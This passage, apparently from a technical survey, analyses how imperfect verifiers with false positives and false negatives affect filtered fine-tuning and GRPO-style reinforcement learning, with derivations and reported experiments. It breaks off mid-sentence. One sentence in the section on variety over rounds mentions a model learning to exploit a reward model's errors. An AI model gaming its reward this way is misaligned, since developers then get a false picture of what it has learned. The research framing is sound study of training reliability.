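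In most programming languages, accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests gave better results than requiring them to pass every test. The benefit depended on the quality of the tests. On LBPP, a difficult benchmark, reducing the threshold to 70% lowered the score by half a point with basic tests and raised it by about a point with tests that targeted edge cases. These differences are small for averages over three training runs, so the dependence on test quality is less certain than the effect of problem difficulty.

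The basic tests were weak verifiers in any case. Human programmers wrote new tests for 300 of the solutions, 200 accepted by the basic tests and 100 rejected. Of the rejected solutions, 49% passed the tests written by junior experts. Cohen's kappa between the generated and the human tests was 0.07, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both figures refer to the same human tests, only about 57% of the accepted solutions passed them. By that standard, about 54% of the whole sample was correct before filtering, so filtering raised the share of correct solutions by only about three percentage points, which had to offset the loss of hard problems.

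Because a stronger model wrote the solutions, the experiments leave open what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own.

### Variety over many rounds

Repeated training can reduce variety even if the verifier is perfect, because each round uses a limited number of responses. Suppose each round trains the model to reproduce N accepted responses to one prompt. Two responses from the new model copy the same training example with probability 1/N, so the chance that they use different methods is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/N each round. After ten rounds, about 35% of the original variety remains if N is 10, and about 90% if N is 100. A stricter filter lowers N and speeds up the loss. Real models lose variety more slowly if they can relearn a method from other prompts.

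*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a pattern consistent with this in mathematical reasoning. When every round used the same number of samples, performance improved and then declined, even though a reward model filtered the data. When the number grew each round, performance mostly kept rising but declined somewhat after very long training. Limited samples may not be the only cause of the decline, because a model can also learn to exploit a reward model's errors.

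Xiong and colleagues observed the loss of variety during training. They compared RAFT with reinforcement learning methods on mathematical problems, sampling 1,024 prompts per iteration and four responses per prompt. They also tested RAFT++, which also trains only on accepted responses but reweights them to account for changes in the model since they were generated, and limits the size of each update. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks.

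| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++, which trains only on accepted responses, came within a point of GRPO, which also uses the rejected ones. RAFT++ learned faster at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. By then, the entropy of RAFT++'s responses was low, while GRPO's had fallen more slowly. Xiong and colleagues conclude that rejected responses help the model keep exploring. A change to the update limit that kept entropy higher also improved RAFT++ late in training, which supports this explanation.

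Rejected responses were not always useful. Reinforce, a simpler reinforcement learning method, rewards an accepted response with +1 and a rejected one with −1. Leaving out prompts where every response was wrong produced the largest improvement in Reinforce. RAFT-style training and GRPO both ignore such prompts automatically.

These experiments used the math-verify library as the verifier. Rule-based checkers like this mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so the results are informative about false negatives but not about a verifier that accepts many wrong answers.

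### The link to regularised reinforcement learning

Dorner and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the similar results. Reinforcement learning often maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β)

With a reward of 1 for accepted responses and 0 for rejected ones, the probability of each accepted response increases by a factor of exp(1/β) relative to that of each rejected one. As β approaches zero, the probability of a rejected response also approaches zero, and the distribution converges to the one that rejection sampling produces. In the running example with a deterministic verifier, accuracy is 35% at β = 1, 51% at β = 0.5 and 68% at β = 0.2, and it approaches the 69% that rejection sampling achieves. Dorner and colleagues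 suggest that the ceiling on selection may therefore also apply to reinforcement learning.

This argument holds only if the reward is a fixed function of the response. If the verifier's errors are random, a correct response earns an average reward of T and an incorrect one earns F. The same formula then multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(J/β), which has no upper limit. At β = 0.2, accuracy is 93% instead of 68%, and it approaches 100% as β falls. Whether errors are random or systematic therefore matters in the same way as it does for repeated fine-tuning. The result describes only the best possible model, and a real training run may stop well before reaching it.

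### When wrong examples outvote correct ones

In the idealised case, a model trained on data that is 69% correct is right 69% of the time. Feng and colleagues analysed a setting where it can do better. A model labels examples as belonging to one of two classes, a verifier filters the labels, and a simple linear classifier trains on the remaining ones. With unlimited data, they prove that the classifier becomes perfect if

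Tp > F(1 − p)

and learns the opposite of every correct label if the inequality is reversed. In other words, the precision of the filtered data must exceed one half. The running example meets this condition although 31% of its labels are wrong, because the correct labels outvote the wrong ones. With a likelihood ratio of 9, a base rate just above 0.1 would be enough.

Language models are much less predictable than this. Questions usually have many possible wrong answers, so the correct answer might win the vote with fewer than half of the examples. But if a systematic error makes the same wrong answer recur, the wrong examples do not cancel out, and that answer may win.

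Feng and colleagues tested the theory on the eigenvalue task by adding random false positives to a perfect filter. They measured verifier quality by T/(T + F), which is 0.5 for a useless filter and 1 for one without false positives. The new transformer began to outperform the old one at about 0.65, where the filter accepts just over half of the wrong predictions and about a third of the training examples are correct. Feng and colleagues consider this close to the predicted threshold, but an initial accuracy of 20.2% implies a threshold of 0.80. The two numbers need not agree, because the theorem concerns perfect accuracy and the experiment only compared the new transformer with the old one. Across all settings, a better filter gave a more accurate model.

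In another experiment, Llama-2 was fine-tuned on its own news summaries after different filters had selected them. Training on the summaries to which Llama-2 itself assigned the highest probability produced a better model than the original. Summaries selected by Llama-3 were about as useful as a random selection, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2. A model that writes better is therefore not necessarily better at verifying another model's output.

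### Where repeated filtering leads

In the deterministic case above, the model stops changing after one round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where the verifier is also deterministic but the model keeps changing, because it adds fresh random variation to its responses in every round. The model is a linear regression, and the verifier accepts a response if it is close enough to the verifier's own prediction, which may be biased.

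In a one-dimensional example, the correct answer is 0 and the verifier accepts anything between −0.5 and 1.5. The model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the accepted answers have a mean of 0.11. If each new model's answers are normally distributed with the mean of the last accepted answers and the same standard deviation, the next two rounds give means of 0.39 and 0.47, and the sequence approaches 0.5, the middle of the accepted interval. The error in the mean therefore falls from 1 to 0.11 in the first round, then grows toward 0.5.

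Yi and colleagues prove that repeated training leads the model to the centre of the verifier's knowledge, and that the filter's strictness affects only the speed. If the verifier is biased, early gains therefore level off and may reverse. These gains can still be large. A small image model that started with 500 handwritten digits produced clear digits after 40 rounds of filtered training, while the same model without a filter deteriorated badly.

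Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analyse a regression in which the verifier has no bias and accepts a response if its error is between −δ and δ. When δ is small compared with the random variation σ in the model's responses, the accepted errors spread almost evenly over that range, so their average is close to zero even if the model's average error is not. By a Taylor expansion, when the model estimates a single number and its initial error is small, one round reduces the error to about δ²/(3σ²) of its previous size. With δ = σ/2, the error shrinks to a twelfth, and the verifier accepts 38% of responses. With δ = σ/10, it shrinks to one three-hundredth, but the verifier accepts only 8%. When the developer retrains all coefficients repeatedly with a tight enough filter, the initial error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

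The improvement depends on variation in the responses. If the model gives nearly the same answer to a question every time, the filter mostly selects questions the model already answers well, and in this theory training on them helps little. Feng and colleagues' transformer did improve under similar conditions, so a linear regression probably misses some of what a neural network learns from solved problems.

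Sheen and Zhou also find that a stricter filter can make the result worse even when the verifier is unbiased. When training updates only some of the model's coefficients, as many parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods do, errors in the frozen coefficients add noise to the training data. The filter can't fully remove this noise, and averaging it out takes many accepted samples, but a stricter filter accepts fewer. Prediction error therefore first falls and then rises as δ shrinks. If d − s coefficients stay frozen and the original model learned from n real examples, the filter's harm and benefit balance when δ is roughly √((d − s)/n), which is about the size of the prediction error that the frozen coefficients cause.

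## How verifier errors change the reinforcement learning update

Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected responses, so false negatives affect the update as directly as false positives do. If the errors are random, the two error rates combine in a simple way.

### What is left of the reward

Let r* be the reward a perfect verifier would give, 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and let r be the reward the response actually gets. With random errors, the average reward is T for a correct response and F for an incorrect one. One formula covers both cases:

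E[r | r*] = F + J r*

The errors therefore add F to the average reward of every response and multiply the difference between correct and incorrect responses by J. With the lenient verifier from the earlier sections (T = 0.9, F = 0.1), the average reward is 0.9 for correct responses and 0.1 for incorrect ones, instead of 1 and 0.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. On average, that mean is F + J × mean(r*), so subtracting it cancels F and leaves J × (r* − mean(r*)). This is J times the difference that a perfect verifier would produce.

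The algorithm then multiplies this difference by the response's score, which is the gradient of its log-probability. Moving the model's parameters in the direction of the score makes the response more probable. Random errors depend only on whether the response is correct, so J factors out of the average. The expected update therefore points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier and is J times as long. Cai and colleagues show that using a group of n responses also multiplies the update by 1 − 1/n (7/8 for groups of eight), because each response's own reward is part of the mean. This factor is the same with a perfect verifier.

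### Signal and noise in one update

A model with only two outcomes shows how large the update is. Suppose the model has a single parameter, the log-odds that its response is correct. The score is then 1 − p for a correct response and −p for an incorrect one, and the expected update is

p × T × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × F × p = J p(1 − p)

This is the signal. It is largest at p = 0.5 and vanishes on prompts that the model always or never solves.

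Each response gives only a noisy estimate of it. Once the mean reward a has been subtracted, a response contributes (r − a)(r* − p). If the verdicts are weak, r and r* are almost independent, and the variance of this product is about a(1 − a) × p(1 − p). Dividing the signal by the standard deviation gives

J p(1 − p) / √(a(1 − a) × p(1 − p)) = J √(p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a))) = φ

The verdict correlation φ is therefore the signal-to-noise ratio of a single response. Averaging over N responses raises the ratio to φ√N, so the number of responses needed for a given reliability is proportional to 1/φ². With T = 0.6, F = 0.4 and p = 0.5, φ is 0.2, and the average update reaches twice its standard error after about 100 responses. With T = 0.55 and F = 0.45, this takes about 400. When φ is small, each verdict contains about 0.72 φ² bits of information, so the number of responses needed is inversely proportional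 to the information per verdict.

The calculation with one parameter fails for strong verdicts. It gives zero noise for a perfect verifier at p = 0.5, because every response contributes exactly 0.25. A language model has billions of parameters, and most of what distinguishes one response from another, such as its wording, is unrelated to correctness. The noise in those directions is proportional to √(a(1 − a)), whether verdicts are weak or strong. On a given prompt, the signal-to-noise ratio is then proportional to φ again. By this measure, training with the lenient verifier takes 1.9 times as many responses as training with a perfect one at p = 0.2, and 4 times as many at p = 0.05, although J is 0.8 in both cases.

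Learning theorists found a similar effect long before language models. In *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), Angluin and Laird showed that when each training label is flipped with probability η, where η is less than one half, a number of examples proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)² is enough. Here T is 1 − η and F is η, so 1 − 2η is J, which equals φ at p = 0.5. Natarajan and colleagues (2013) allowed different error rates for the two labels and obtained an error bound proportional to 1/J, so the number of examples again grows as 1/J². Neither result covers a learner that produces its own examples, as in reinforcement learning, where p changes as the model learns and φ changes with it.

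### What the standard deviation adds

Gupta and Joshi point out that scaling by J is exact only when the algorithm subtracts the mean and stops there. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which in a large group is σ = √(a(1 − a)). The average advantages are then

correct: (T − a)/σ = J(1 − p)/σ

incorrect: (F − a)/σ = −Jp/σ

and the gap between them is J/σ. With the lenient verifier at p = 0.2, the averages are 1.46 and −0.36, a gap of 1.82. A perfect verifier would give 2 and −0.5, a gap of 2.5. The first gap is 73% of the second, which is φ again. A perfect verifier's gap is always 1/√(p(1 − p)), and dividing J/σ by that gives φ. So errors shrink the expected GRPO update by φ, while they shrink the version without the standard deviation, known as Dr. GRPO, by J.

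Verifiers A (T = 0.5, F = 0) and B (T = 1, F = 0.5) from the section on information both have a J of 0.5. But at p = 0.1, φ is 0.69 for A and 0.30 for B, so GRPO initially learns more than twice as fast with A.

### The equation of motion

*Rate or Fate?* turns this gap into a theory of how accuracy on a single prompt changes during training. The expected change in the log-odds is the learning rate η times p(1 − p)J/σ, and p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as the log-odds. Together these give

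dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where t counts training steps. Rad and colleagues write p for the share of wrong responses, but their equation has the same form with the sign reversed.

Everything on the right except J is positive, so J alone decides the direction:

- If J is positive, p rises towards 1.
- If J is zero, p has no systematic tendency to change.
- If J is negative, p falls towards 0.

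Rad and colleagues conclude that if J is positive, the verifier's quality affects only how fast the model learns, and even with a poor verifier the model eventually solves the prompt. The model must sometimes solve the prompt to begin with, because if p is zero, there is no correct response to reinforce and the update is zero.

The paper also states that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Its printed formula for the relative speed contains 1/J, but its equation of motion implies φ instead. At p = 0.5, φ equals J if the two error rates are equal, so a J of 0.5 does double the training time. At p = 0.1, learning is 1.5 times slower with verifier A than with a perfect verifier, and 3.3 times slower with verifier B.

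A fuller version of the theory divides correct responses into several solution methods and incorrect ones into several typical mistakes. The speed then gets an extra factor, the probability that two random correct responses use the same method plus the probability that two random incorrect ones make the same mistake. With four equally common methods and ten equally common mistakes, the factor is 0.35, compared with 2 when there is one of each. As long as J is positive, the most common correct method gradually displaces the others, while the mistakes become more evenly spread. Verifier errors change how fast this happens, but the model loses variety among its correct solutions even with a perfect verifier.

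### The last few errors

The two kinds of error slow training at different stages. When the model almost always solves the prompt, a verifier with false negatives still rejects many responses, and nearly all of them are correct. At p = 0.99, the lenient verifier rejects 108 of 1,000 responses, of which only 9 are wrong. The standard deviation σ settles at √(T(1 − T)), and the remaining error rate 1 − p shrinks as

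σ/(ηJt)

If T is 1, only wrong responses are rejected. Rejections become rare, σ approaches zero, and dividing by it makes each rejection count for more. The remaining error then shrinks as

4/(η²Jt²)

Cutting a small error rate to a hundredth takes 100 times as many steps with false negatives and 10 times as many without them.

However, this result assumes very large groups. In a group of eight with one rejection, the rejected response has an advantage of −√7 (about −2.65), however rare rejections are overall. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot amplify it further, so with groups of eight the error eventually shrinks as 1/t even for a perfect verifier. The table compares three verifiers with a J of 0.8. It gives the training time from p = 0.05 as a multiple of the time with a perfect verifier and the same group size. The times are calculated from the equation of motion and, for groups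 of eight, from the exact average advantages.

| Verifier | To 50%, very large groups | To 99.9%, very large groups | To 50%, groups of 8 | To 99.9%, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only false positives (T = 1, F = 0.2) | 1.72 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| Both (T = 0.9, F = 0.1) | 1.52 | 5.6 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Only false negatives (T = 0.8, F = 0) | 1.15 | 7.3 | 1.22 | 1.55 |

False positives do more harm early in training and false negatives later. With groups of eight, though, the difference is modest, and 1/J, or 1.25, is a tolerable first guess.

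In the paper's training runs at J = 0.3, the model did slightly worse with only false positives than with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite this in support of their late-stage result, but that result predicts the opposite. The runs fit what their equation predicts for early training. At the model's initial accuracy of about 13%, the advantage gap is 2.3 times as large with only false negatives as with only false positives, and the runs ended long before the model had solved most of its problems.

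### Assumptions behind the equation

The theory holds under these conditions:

- The errors are random, with one T for all correct responses and one F for all incorrect ones. If T and F change during training, the equation gives only the current direction.
- Groups are large enough for the mean and standard deviation to be nearly exact. Smaller groups add random fluctuations to p, of a size proportional to 1/√n.
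- Steps are small, and the responses come from the current model. The clipping rule in GRPO, which limits how much one update can change a response's probability, then has no first-order effect.
- What the model learns from one prompt does not change its responses to another.
- No penalty holds the model near its starting point.

Many developers do add such a penalty, usually based on the KL divergence. In this theory it pulls p back towards its original value p₀, and training stops where the pull balances the reward:

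log-odds(p) − log-odds(p₀) = k × J p(1 − p)/σ

Here k is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. With p₀ = 0.2 and k = 10, the model reaches 87% accuracy with a perfect verifier, 81% with the lenient verifier, and 39% with a weak one that has T = 0.6 and F = 0.4. So with a KL penalty, verifier errors slow learning and also lower final accuracy. The penalty also keeps a misleading verifier from driving accuracy to zero.

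The exact stopping points depend on how the theory models the penalty. If both the reward and the penalty act through ordinary gradient steps on the log-odds, the factor p(1 − p) on the right disappears, but the final accuracy still depends on J/σ.

### More mixed groups, fewer correct rewards

GRPO needs a group to contain both accepted and rejected responses for an update. On hard prompts, false positives make such groups more common. The following figures are for groups of eight and also show how many of the rewarded responses are correct.

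| Base rate p | Mixed groups, perfect verifier | Mixed groups, lenient verifier | Rewarded responses that are correct, lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 70% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 91% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 99% | 90% |

At p = 0.05, the lenient verifier doubles the share of groups that produce an update, but more than two thirds of the responses it rewards are wrong. In 56% of the mixed groups, every rewarded response is wrong, so any correct response in the group receives a negative advantage.

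The expected update still favors correct responses. Of 1,000 responses, 50 are correct, and the verifier rewards 45 of them. It also rewards 95 of the 950 incorrect responses, but it penalizes the other 855. These penalties offset the mistaken rewards only if the model makes similar mistakes many times, because a mistake that appears once and is rewarded has no matching penalty.

Many training setups discard groups with identical rewards to save computation. With a perfect verifier, this removes every group from a prompt that the model never solves. With the lenient verifier, 57% of these groups stay in the training batch and add only noise.

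### Is a pass rate of one half the best target?

The signal J p(1 − p) peaks at p = 0.5, which seems to favour prompts of medium difficulty. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, recommend steering groups towards a pass rate of 50%. Their four reasons all concern the verdicts in a group. At 50%, the entropy of the rewards is highest, a group is most likely to contain both accepted and rejected responses, the advantages have the largest total size, and the number of pairs of one accepted and one rejected response is greatest.

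All four quantities depend on the observable acceptance rate a, not on the base rate p, which determines whether there is anything to learn. If T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, a is 0.5 when p is 0.5. With other verifiers, a and p can differ widely. With verifier A (T = 0.5, F = 0), a pass rate of 50% means the model already solves the prompt every time. With verifier B (T = 1, F = 0.5), the same pass rate means the model never solves it. In both cases, the target selects prompts with no signal.

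When the error rates are known, the equation of motion gives a better target than 50%. For A, learning is fastest at p = 0.45, where the pass rate is 23%. For B, it is fastest at p = 0.55, where the pass rate is 77%. Without an estimate of T and F, a developer cannot know how far to move the target. Zhu and colleagues describe 50% as a target for the reward signal, not as the best possible choice of training problems.

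Prefix Sampling changes the difficulty of a task instead of choosing different tasks. The model makes eight attempts. If only one or two pass, it starts new attempts from the opening steps of a passing one, and if six or seven pass, it starts from the opening steps of a failing one. A controller adjusts the length of the replayed part to bring the pass rate closer to 50%. With the lenient verifier at p = 0.05, a passing attempt chosen for replay would be wrong 68% of the time, so the replayed steps would often lead the model toward a wrong answer.

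The method did work on software tasks graded by unit tests. With this method, Qwen3-14B matched ordinary training's best SWE-bench Verified score of 27.4% in 66 hours instead of 133, and its own best score was 29.5%. Each score averages eight evaluations of one training run, so the scores don't show how much results vary between runs. Zhu and colleagues also report that mixed groups per batch rose from 25.9 to 36.7, but false positives would also raise that count, so the benchmark scores are better evidence. They did not vary the tests' error rates, so the experiment can't show at what error rates an observed pass rate of 50% stops being a good target.

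### Backward and forward corrections

If the developer knows T and F, it seems possible to undo their effect. Cai and colleagues propose two ways. The backward correction solves the formula for the average reward for r*:

corrected reward = (r − F)/J

With the lenient verifier, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125. Correct responses then average 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and incorrect ones average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

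The corrected rewards have the right averages but vary more, because dividing by J divides the variance by J². With T = 0.6 and F = 0.4, an accepted response gets a reward of 3 and a rejected one gets −2. The variance among correct responses is then 6, compared with 0.24 before the correction and zero for a perfect verifier. Signal and noise grow by the same factor, so φ is unchanged and the correction can't reduce the number of responses needed for a reliable update.

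The forward correction needs only T. It replaces the advantage with a weight:

accepted: 1 − T

rejected: −T

With T = 0.9, accepted responses have a weight of 0.1 and rejected ones have a weight of −0.9. The average weight is T(1 − T) − (1 − T)T = 0 for correct responses and F − T = −J for incorrect ones, so on average the update directly lowers only the probability of incorrect responses. Because probabilities must sum to one, the average update still points in the same direction as the true gradient, again scaled by J.

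Cai and colleagues favor the forward correction partly because it avoids dividing by a small J, which would inflate the variance. But its weight is r − T, the reward minus a constant. Any other constant would give the same expected direction, though the choice affects the noise. T is a good choice on a nearly solved prompt, where the average reward is close to T. At p = 0.05, the lenient verifier's average reward is only 0.14, and subtracting T makes the mean squared weight almost six times as large as subtracting 0.14 would. On hard prompts, the forward correction should therefore be noisier than ordinary subtraction of the mean.

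### How group normalisation cancels a correction

Both corrections multiply the reward r by one constant and add another. In GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes the added constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier. Correcting the rewards before passing them to standard GRPO therefore leaves the advantages unchanged, except for a slight difference caused by the tiny constant added to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero.

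Cai and colleagues explain this in an appendix and work around it. For the backward correction, they subtract the mean reward of the other responses in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing scale. For the forward correction, they use the weight r − T directly, without subtracting a group mean.

This workaround makes it difficult to tell what the correction contributes. Even without dividing by the standard deviation, subtracting the mean cancels F, and the backward correction only multiplies the reward term by 1/J. A larger learning rate and a weaker KL penalty would have the same effect. AdamW, the optimiser used in the experiments, also adjusts its steps for the size of the gradient, so it should offset much of the change.

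### What the corrections achieved

In one set of experiments, Cai and colleagues added random errors, with T = 0.8 and F = 0.1, to the rewards used to train small math models. Both corrections brought the average score on the Qwen and Llama models close to the score from training with clean rewards.

They also varied the assumed error rates one at a time to see what happens when a developer gets them wrong. The backward correction worked well when the developer underestimated the noise and less well when the developer overestimated it, while the forward correction was barely affected. The assumed J ranged only from 0.6 to 0.8 around the true 0.7, so the test gives little evidence about large mistakes.

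In the experiment with real verifier errors, a rule-based checker provided the main reward, and the TinyV model rechecked a random tenth of the responses it rejected. These "appeals" recovered some correct responses and gave a running estimate of T for the forward correction. The table gives average scores on six mathematical benchmarks.

| Model | Rule-based checker | With appeals | With appeals and forward correction |
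|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain checker on all four models. Appeals alone lowered scores on three of them, perhaps because TinyV introduced false positives.

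The gains are consistent, but the theory doesn't explain them well, because uncorrected training should already move in the right direction when errors are random. Something else that changed along with the correction may be responsible. One candidate is dropping the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much weight each prompt gets. Another is the effect of the forward correction on groups in which the checker rejects all eight responses. These groups don't contribute to the update in standard GRPO, but the forward weights push the model away from all eight responses, which may encourage it to try something new. Separating these effects would require a run with the new scaling and uncorrected rewards, which the comparisons with injected errors did not include.

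In another experiment, Cai and colleagues made the false negative rate depend on the format of the answer, 5% for some formats and 45% for others. The false positive rate was 20% throughout, so J was positive in every format. Without correction, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the backward and forward corrections, it rose to 31.2% and 31.9%, respectively. If the errors had been random, a positive J would have slowed learning but not lowered the score. A correction with one constant T and one constant F cannot remove a bias that differs between formats, so much of the large recovery probably came from the other changes in the algorithm.

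### Correcting the standard deviation

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies a similar correction but treats the standard deviation of the rewards separately. For Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the corrected update equals on average the update that true rewards would give. For standard GRPO, the correction is exact only if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the true rewards, √(p(1 − p)). The algorithm can't observe this value, so it has to use an estimate.

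Solving a = Tp + F(1 − p) for p shows how such an estimate can work:

p(1 − p) = (a − F)(T − a)/J²

Uncorrected GRPO shrinks the update on each prompt by a factor of φ, which changes the balance between prompts because φ varies with p. With the lenient verifier, the update shrinks by half at p = 0.05 but by only a fifth at p = 0.5. Dividing by the true standard deviation would restore the weights that a perfect verifier would give.

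The estimate is unreliable in small groups. Suppose the lenient verifier accepts one response out of eight. The observed pass rate is 0.125, barely above F, so the estimated standard deviation is only 0.17, and the accepted response gets an advantage of 6.3 instead of the usual 2.65. On a prompt that the model never solves, 38% of groups have exactly one accepted response, and the correction more than doubles an update that is pure noise. If F were 0.15, the estimated variance would be negative. *Noise-corrected GRPO* replaces negative values with a small positive constant. Its guarantee for standard GRPO is only approximate and improves as the variance estimate becomes more precise.

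## Training experiments with random verifier errors

The equation of motion predicts that random errors slow learning but leave the model's final accuracy unchanged, as long as J is positive. To test this, researchers randomly reverse some of a trusted checker's verdicts during training, then evaluate the trained model with the unaltered checker. Reported effects range from no measurable loss of accuracy to complete collapse.

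### Code generation at different values of J

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with GRPO, using 10,239 problems, groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. Every run made two passes through the data, or 1,410 steps. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs per setting. The untrained model solved 12.8% of them. The last column is the initial learning speed that the equation of motion gives for groups of eight at that base rate.

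| J | T | F | Accuracy after training | Gain relative to J = 1 | Predicted speed relative to J = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% | 73% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% | 40% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 14.6% | 23% | 27% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | 8% | 0% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% | −158% | −8% |

When J is positive, the predicted speeds rank the settings correctly and are reasonably close to the measured gains. But the runs can't show whether models trained with noisy verifiers would eventually catch up with the one trained with a perfect verifier. Accuracy rose throughout training at every positive J, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where it would have ended. At the predicted initial speeds, a run with J = 0.3 would need about 4,200 steps if the verifier's only errors were false negatives, or 5,300 if they were false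 positives, to match what the run with a perfect verifier achieved in 1,410.

Accuracy fell in the run with a negative J, as the equation predicted, but much faster than it should have. For a J of −0.1 and groups of eight, the predicted maximum rate of decline is 15% of the speed of clean learning, whatever the base rates of the individual problems. The model lost almost all of its ability in the time clean training took to gain eight points. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer responses that exceed the length limit. Their software gives such responses a reward of zero, which would add false negatives and lower J further.

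### Errors shared by a whole group

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used a different kind of random error. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, with 16 responses per group and no KL penalty. Each program's reward was the fraction of its three unit tests that it passed. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, a single random draw determined whether all of the group's test results were reversed or none were. The table gives the average reward on 90 validation problems late in training, at steps 239 and 259. The untrained model scored 0.487.

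| Groups reversed | J | Runs | Late reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 4 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 0.355 |

Reversing the rewards in a fifth of all groups lowered the validation score by less than a percentage point. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it accounts for variation between training runs but not for the choice of validation problems. Plesner and colleagues therefore don't claim a general tolerance threshold. In a smaller test on graduate-level science questions, which used a related algorithm and one run per setting, the best score was 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30% of groups reversed.

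A pure slowdown could explain the larger loss at 40%. Reversing a group negates its advantages, so the average advantage is J times the clean one, or a fifth at J = 0.2. The clean runs took 209 steps on average to reach their best score. A run at a fifth of that speed would need about 1,000, far more than the 259 steps these figures are based on. Other results from the same experiment also fit a slowdown. Reversing 40% of groups lowered the share of programs that passed all tests on the first attempt from 81.4% to 75.6%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 89.4%. These two shares come from two runs per setting, each at its best checkpoint.

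At a 50% error rate, the runs reached an average best reward of 0.599 but later fell to an average of 0.355, below the untrained model's score. J is zero for the test results at this rate, but Plesner and colleagues also applied a penalty of −0.25 for a missing code block and never reversed it, so a model could still learn to present its program correctly.

Reversing results for single responses did more damage at the same error rate. The table shows the best validation reward when each result had a 10% chance of being wrong.

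| Level of the random draw | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test of one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The rows for single responses and single tests come from two runs for Qwen3 and one for GLM4, so the exact losses are uncertain. Plesner and colleagues point out that errors drawn separately can scramble the ranking of responses within a group, while an error applied to the whole group either preserves or reverses it.

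Groups in which all responses are equally good probably add to the difference. If all 16 programs are correct, the group gives GRPO no training signal, and reversing all 16 rewards doesn't change that. If each response has an independent 10% chance of an error, 81% of these groups contain at least one wrong reward. A single rejected program then gets an advantage of about −3.8, although it is as good as the others. As the model improves, more groups are entirely correct, so errors on single responses cause more groups to add only noise to training.

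Developers therefore can't infer much from the result for whole groups about a verifier whose errors fall on individual responses. Errors in real rule-based checkers seem to fall somewhere between these two cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between failures within groups of eight, though the difficulty of the shared prompt may account for part of it.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, also reversed rewards for a whole question at a time, but they trained on mathematics with PPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02% when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, and to 75.85% when all rewards were correct. With 50% reversed, the model did not learn. On a reversed question, J is −1, so training on that question alone would teach wrong answers. With 40% reversed, the model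 still improved because what it learned from the other 60% carried over.

The model kept about 95% of the gain at a J of only 0.2, but part of that gain may have come from learning the answer format. The starting score was below 5%, which suggests that the untrained model often failed to give its answer in the form the checker expected. Learning a format may take much less signal than learning mathematics, so the result may overstate how well learning mathematics tolerates verifier errors.

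### Whether more responses per prompt close the gap

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, an ICML workshop paper, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more training compute can make up for a poor verifier. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO with a KL penalty. They varied compute by sampling 8, 16 or 32 responses per prompt, and they set the false positive and false negative rates to six values each, from 0 to 50%. This gave 108 settings per model, each run once for a single pass through the training problems.

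More responses raised accuracy at every noise level, but models with poor verifiers stayed behind. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that compute can't replace verifier quality. For the final accuracy of the larger model, they fitted the following equation, where M is the false negative rate 1 − T and n is the group size:

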